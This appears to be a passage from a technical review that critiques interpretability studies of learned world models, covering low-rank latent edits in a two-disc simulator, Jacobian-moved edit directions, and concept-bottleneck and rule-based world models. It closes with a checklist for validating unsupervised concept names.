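Larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the model uses the representation. But larger pushes in a random direction would probably also have larger effects, and the study has no such control. It also measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

Zhang also replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn, using three kinds of replacement. The tokens' importance ranking was almost the same for all three. The most important token covered the score and some bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. The test identifies the regions that affect the prediction, but each token covers a sixteenth of the screen and can represent several things at once.

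### An edit that has to last twelve steps

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a much harder test, in which a single edit must redirect a whole predicted future. Their simulator contains two discs that move around a square arena, bouncing off its walls and each other. Eight numbers describe the discs' positions and velocities. The model receives noisy versions of these numbers instead of images, and keeps a memory $z$ of 192 numbers. It trained on pairs of runs that were identical until one component of one disc's velocity changed.

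Liu and Chen first checked that the model could predict the right future when it observed the changed velocity in the usual way. They then tried to produce the same future by editing the memory:

1. For 1,024 pairs of runs, they subtracted the model's memory after observing the original velocity from its memory after observing the changed one.
2. They found the $r$ directions that best account for these differences, using a singular value decomposition, and made them the columns of a matrix $U_r$.
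3. They fitted a linear formula that computes $r$ coefficients, $c$, from the discs' present state and the requested change in velocity.
4. In new cases, they edited the memory once, setting $z^*=z+U_rc$, and ran the model for 12 steps without further observations or corrections.

At test time, the formula doesn't need the memory the model would have had after observing the change, so someone can request a new velocity without first running the altered case.

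A case passed if the edited velocity and the 12-step paths were close enough to the simulator's, the other positions and velocities stayed nearly the same at the moment of the edit, and the motion was physically consistent. At least 80% of cases had to pass, both in runs without collisions and in runs where the discs originally collided and the edit altered their paths. Liu and Chen tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and more directions on three trained models and chose the smallest number that worked on at least two of them. One and two directions failed and four succeeded, but they did not try three.

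They then applied the procedure, without further changes, to three newly trained models. For the first model, 87% of cases passed in runs without collisions and 91% in runs with them. The corresponding figures were 100% and 92% for the second model and 71% and 97% for the third, so two of the three models met the standard. Random edits of the same size failed on all three. On two of the three models, the directions and formula fitted at one time step also worked up to two steps earlier or later.

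The formula also worked for requested changes to both components of a disc's velocity, though Liu and Chen had fitted it only to changes in one. In a typical model, 90% of these cases passed, compared with 97% when the model observed the change directly.

However, the scoring is lenient towards small edits. In runs without collisions, the edited velocity could be wrong by about 0.14 to 0.16 and still pass, while two of the three sizes of requested change were 0.066 and 0.132. The limit on the 12-step paths is also loose enough to miss changes this small. A model could therefore pass in many of these cases even if the edit had no effect. If the three sizes were equally common, it might pass about two-thirds of the time, so the third model's 71% looks weak. The second model's 100% is much more convincing. Pass rates for the largest changes alone would be a better test.

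A similar problem may explain why the test failed for positions. Liu and Chen shifted one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and tried to reproduce the shift with a memory edit. The intended edit passed the basic test on all three models, but so did a random edit and no edit. No model met the further requirement that the edit be specific to the right disc, so Liu and Chen don't count the position edits as a success. If they used the same limits as for velocity, the scoring would have allowed position errors of more than 0.20 and couldn't have detected even the largest shift. The failure isn't evidence that positions are impossible to edit.

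These experiments show that an edit can change a disc's predicted motion. Every action in them was zero, so they don't test whether the model would respond correctly to a command after an edit.

### Why four directions are not four variables

The four individual directions have no fixed meaning, because rotated directions with matching coefficients produce exactly the same edit. The same ambiguity affects a latent recovered only up to a rotation. So although the two discs have four velocity components between them, the method doesn't show that each direction stands for one component. Each trained model also has its own four directions, so a name given to a direction in one model wouldn't carry over to another.

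Four directions may have been enough because Liu and Chen changed only four quantities. If the memory responds roughly linearly to each, four directions can describe all the responses. The discs' state has eight numbers, so a test that also included detectable changes in position might have needed more.

Four numbers also can't replace the model's memory. In a linear approximation of one time step, only about 2% of the squared effect of a change along the four directions stayed within those directions, and the rest spread to other parts of the memory. The four directions can therefore be used to introduce a change, but the model needs its full memory to compute the consequences.

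### Directions that move as the model runs

Ordinary physics can move an edit's effect out of the directions originally edited. Suppose a memory held only a disc's position and velocity, and an edit raised the velocity by 1. With the simulator's time step of 0.25, the difference in (position, velocity) between the edited and unedited runs would start as $(0,1)$ and become $(3,1)$ after 12 steps. Only $1/(3^2+1^2)=10\%$ of its squared length would then lie along the velocity direction, but the difference would still lie along a single direction that one could calculate.

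Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, the same two researchers' follow-up from September, did this calculation for the trained models. At each step they computed the Jacobian, a matrix $J$ that describes how a small change in the present memory alters the next one. Multiplying the original directions by the successive Jacobians gives their predicted position after $k$ steps:

$$U_{4,k}=J_{k-1}\cdots J_1J_0\,U_4.$$

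In three models, the original four directions contained only 0.8% to 13.7% of the edit's squared effect on the memory after one step, while the moved directions contained 86.9% to 97.4%. After 12 steps, the moved directions still contained 87.8% to 98.3%.

To test whether these directions affect the predicted future, Chen and Liu took an unedited run at a later step, added the effect that the Jacobians predicted for that step, and restarted the model. Across nine models, this typically recovered between 74% and 103% of the original edit's improvement. A value above 100% means the restarted run came closer to the intended future than the edited run did.

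The result also held in three models with a different kind of memory, an LSTM, using six directions. For these, Chen and Liu computed the initial edit from the memory the model would have had after observing the change. The experiment therefore supports the claim about how edits move, but it doesn't show that a person could make one with a simple formula.

Calculus guarantees this behavior for a small enough edit in a smooth model. In experiments, it also roughly held for edits large enough to be useful. But when Chen and Liu used a single linear map to predict the full edit's effect on the next eight outputs, the typical error was between 19% and 116% of the true effect, depending on the model and the type of run.

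A direction's meaning can therefore depend on when someone inspects the model. A direction that makes a disc faster immediately after an observation may not represent that change a few steps later. The directions also depend on the discs' motion, so they have to be recalculated for each run.

### Naming concepts in advance

Training with concept labels fixes each variable's name from the start, so it doesn't have to be found afterwards. The concept bottleneck world models in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* learn two vectors for each concept, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. The model estimates the probability that a concept is present, such as a mug in the scene, and a loss on the labels trains this estimate. The model then mixes the two vectors in that proportion and passes the mixture to its later parts.

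Someone has to choose and label the concepts, which here were mostly the presence or absence of particular objects. The average accuracy of 91.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often each object appears. If a mug is in 10% of scenes, a model that always predicts "no mug" is 90% accurate.

The model also has an extra vector for anything the named concepts leave out. A loss discourages overlap between this vector and the concepts, but the vector could still carry information about the mug, in which case switching off the mug concept might not remove the mug from the model's predictions. The dissertation hypothesizes about the effects of such edits but reports no results for them. The evidence that the concepts match their names is therefore classification accuracy, measured by a probe built into the model.

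*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, October 2026) replaces most of the labels with rules. Its Concept-Grounded World Model describes a grid world with statements such as "the agent is in row 1, column 2", each with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. People write the complete rules of the world in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Under one rule, an agent that moves right with no wall in the way will be one cell further right at the next step. The model learns only to recognise the concepts in images. Each label describes a whole run, for example whether the agent ever reached the goal.

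Training a network on rules alone can produce a useless solution. For example, a network can satisfy the rule "if the agent moves right but stays in the same cell, there is a wall to its right" by learning to recognise walls, or by never recognising the agent, which makes the "if" part false. Andreoni and colleagues stop this rule from changing how the network recognises the agent. Without such safeguards, the network learned the concepts poorly. An alternative way of calculating degrees of truth during training failed completely. Another rule-based model, given the same rules and labels, learned only some of the concepts.

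With the right training, the rule-based model recognised the concepts almost perfectly, even with only 50 runs. LeWorldModel did just as well on single images after Andreoni and colleagues used the true concepts to train a linear probe on its latents. But LeWorldModel became less accurate as it predicted further ahead, while the rule-based model stayed accurate because its rules are exact. The main advantage therefore came from supplying the dynamics, which also guarantee the right response to each action once the model has recognised the scene correctly.

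This advantage was large in planning. In a puzzle where the agent slides across ice until it hits something, the rule-based model solved every test, while LeWorldModel solved 69.1%. When the plan could be no longer than the shortest solution, the scores were 100% and 3.6%. In a world where a door began to open and close at every step, they were 94.9% and 7.2%. The door test is uneven, because Andreoni and colleagues gave their model the new rule for the door, while LeWorldModel had no chance to learn it. But it does show that named variables let a person correct one rule without retraining the encoder.

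The price is that someone must already know the world's complete rules. The method also assumes that actions have certain outcomes and that each image shows every concept. A home robot would rarely satisfy any of these assumptions. Cheaper forms of supervision are possible. Peper and colleagues suggest labels that give only a range, such as a position between 2 and 3 metres, and a penalty on the sum of

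$$\|p_t-2p_{t+1}+p_{t+2}\|^2,$$

which discourages sudden changes in a predicted position $p$. A smooth variable need not be the robot's position, so the penalty can refine a name but not supply one.

### What to check before trusting an unsupervised concept

Ketz and Pilly named one of their driving clusters "an oncoming obstacle" after looking at five samples. Before relying on a name like this, a reader should ask for several checks:

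- **Simple baselines.** The concept should detect obstacles better than a suitable probe on raw pixels, the same probe on an untrained network, and a constant guess of the more common answer.
- **Unusual scenes.** If oncoming cars mostly appear on narrow roads, the concept may detect narrow roads. The test data should include wide roads with oncoming cars and narrow roads without them.
- **Empty scenes.** A low value should mean that the road is clear. Ketz and Pilly's vector fails this check by design, because its nearest cluster always gets a 1.
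- **Edits with a correct answer.** Raising the concept should make the model predict what a simulator shows when an obstacle really is there, over many steps, with the rest of the scene unchanged. The same scoring should reject no edit, a random edit of equal size and an edit to a different concept.
- **Different actions after the edit.** With the obstacle added, the model should predict a collision if the car accelerates and a safe stop if it brakes in time. Neither Zhang nor Liu and Chen tested anything like this.
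- **New training runs.** Someone should repeat the whole procedure, including the naming, on freshly trained models. If the "oncoming obstacle" cluster appears in only one of them, its name describes that model and not a concept that the method reliably finds.
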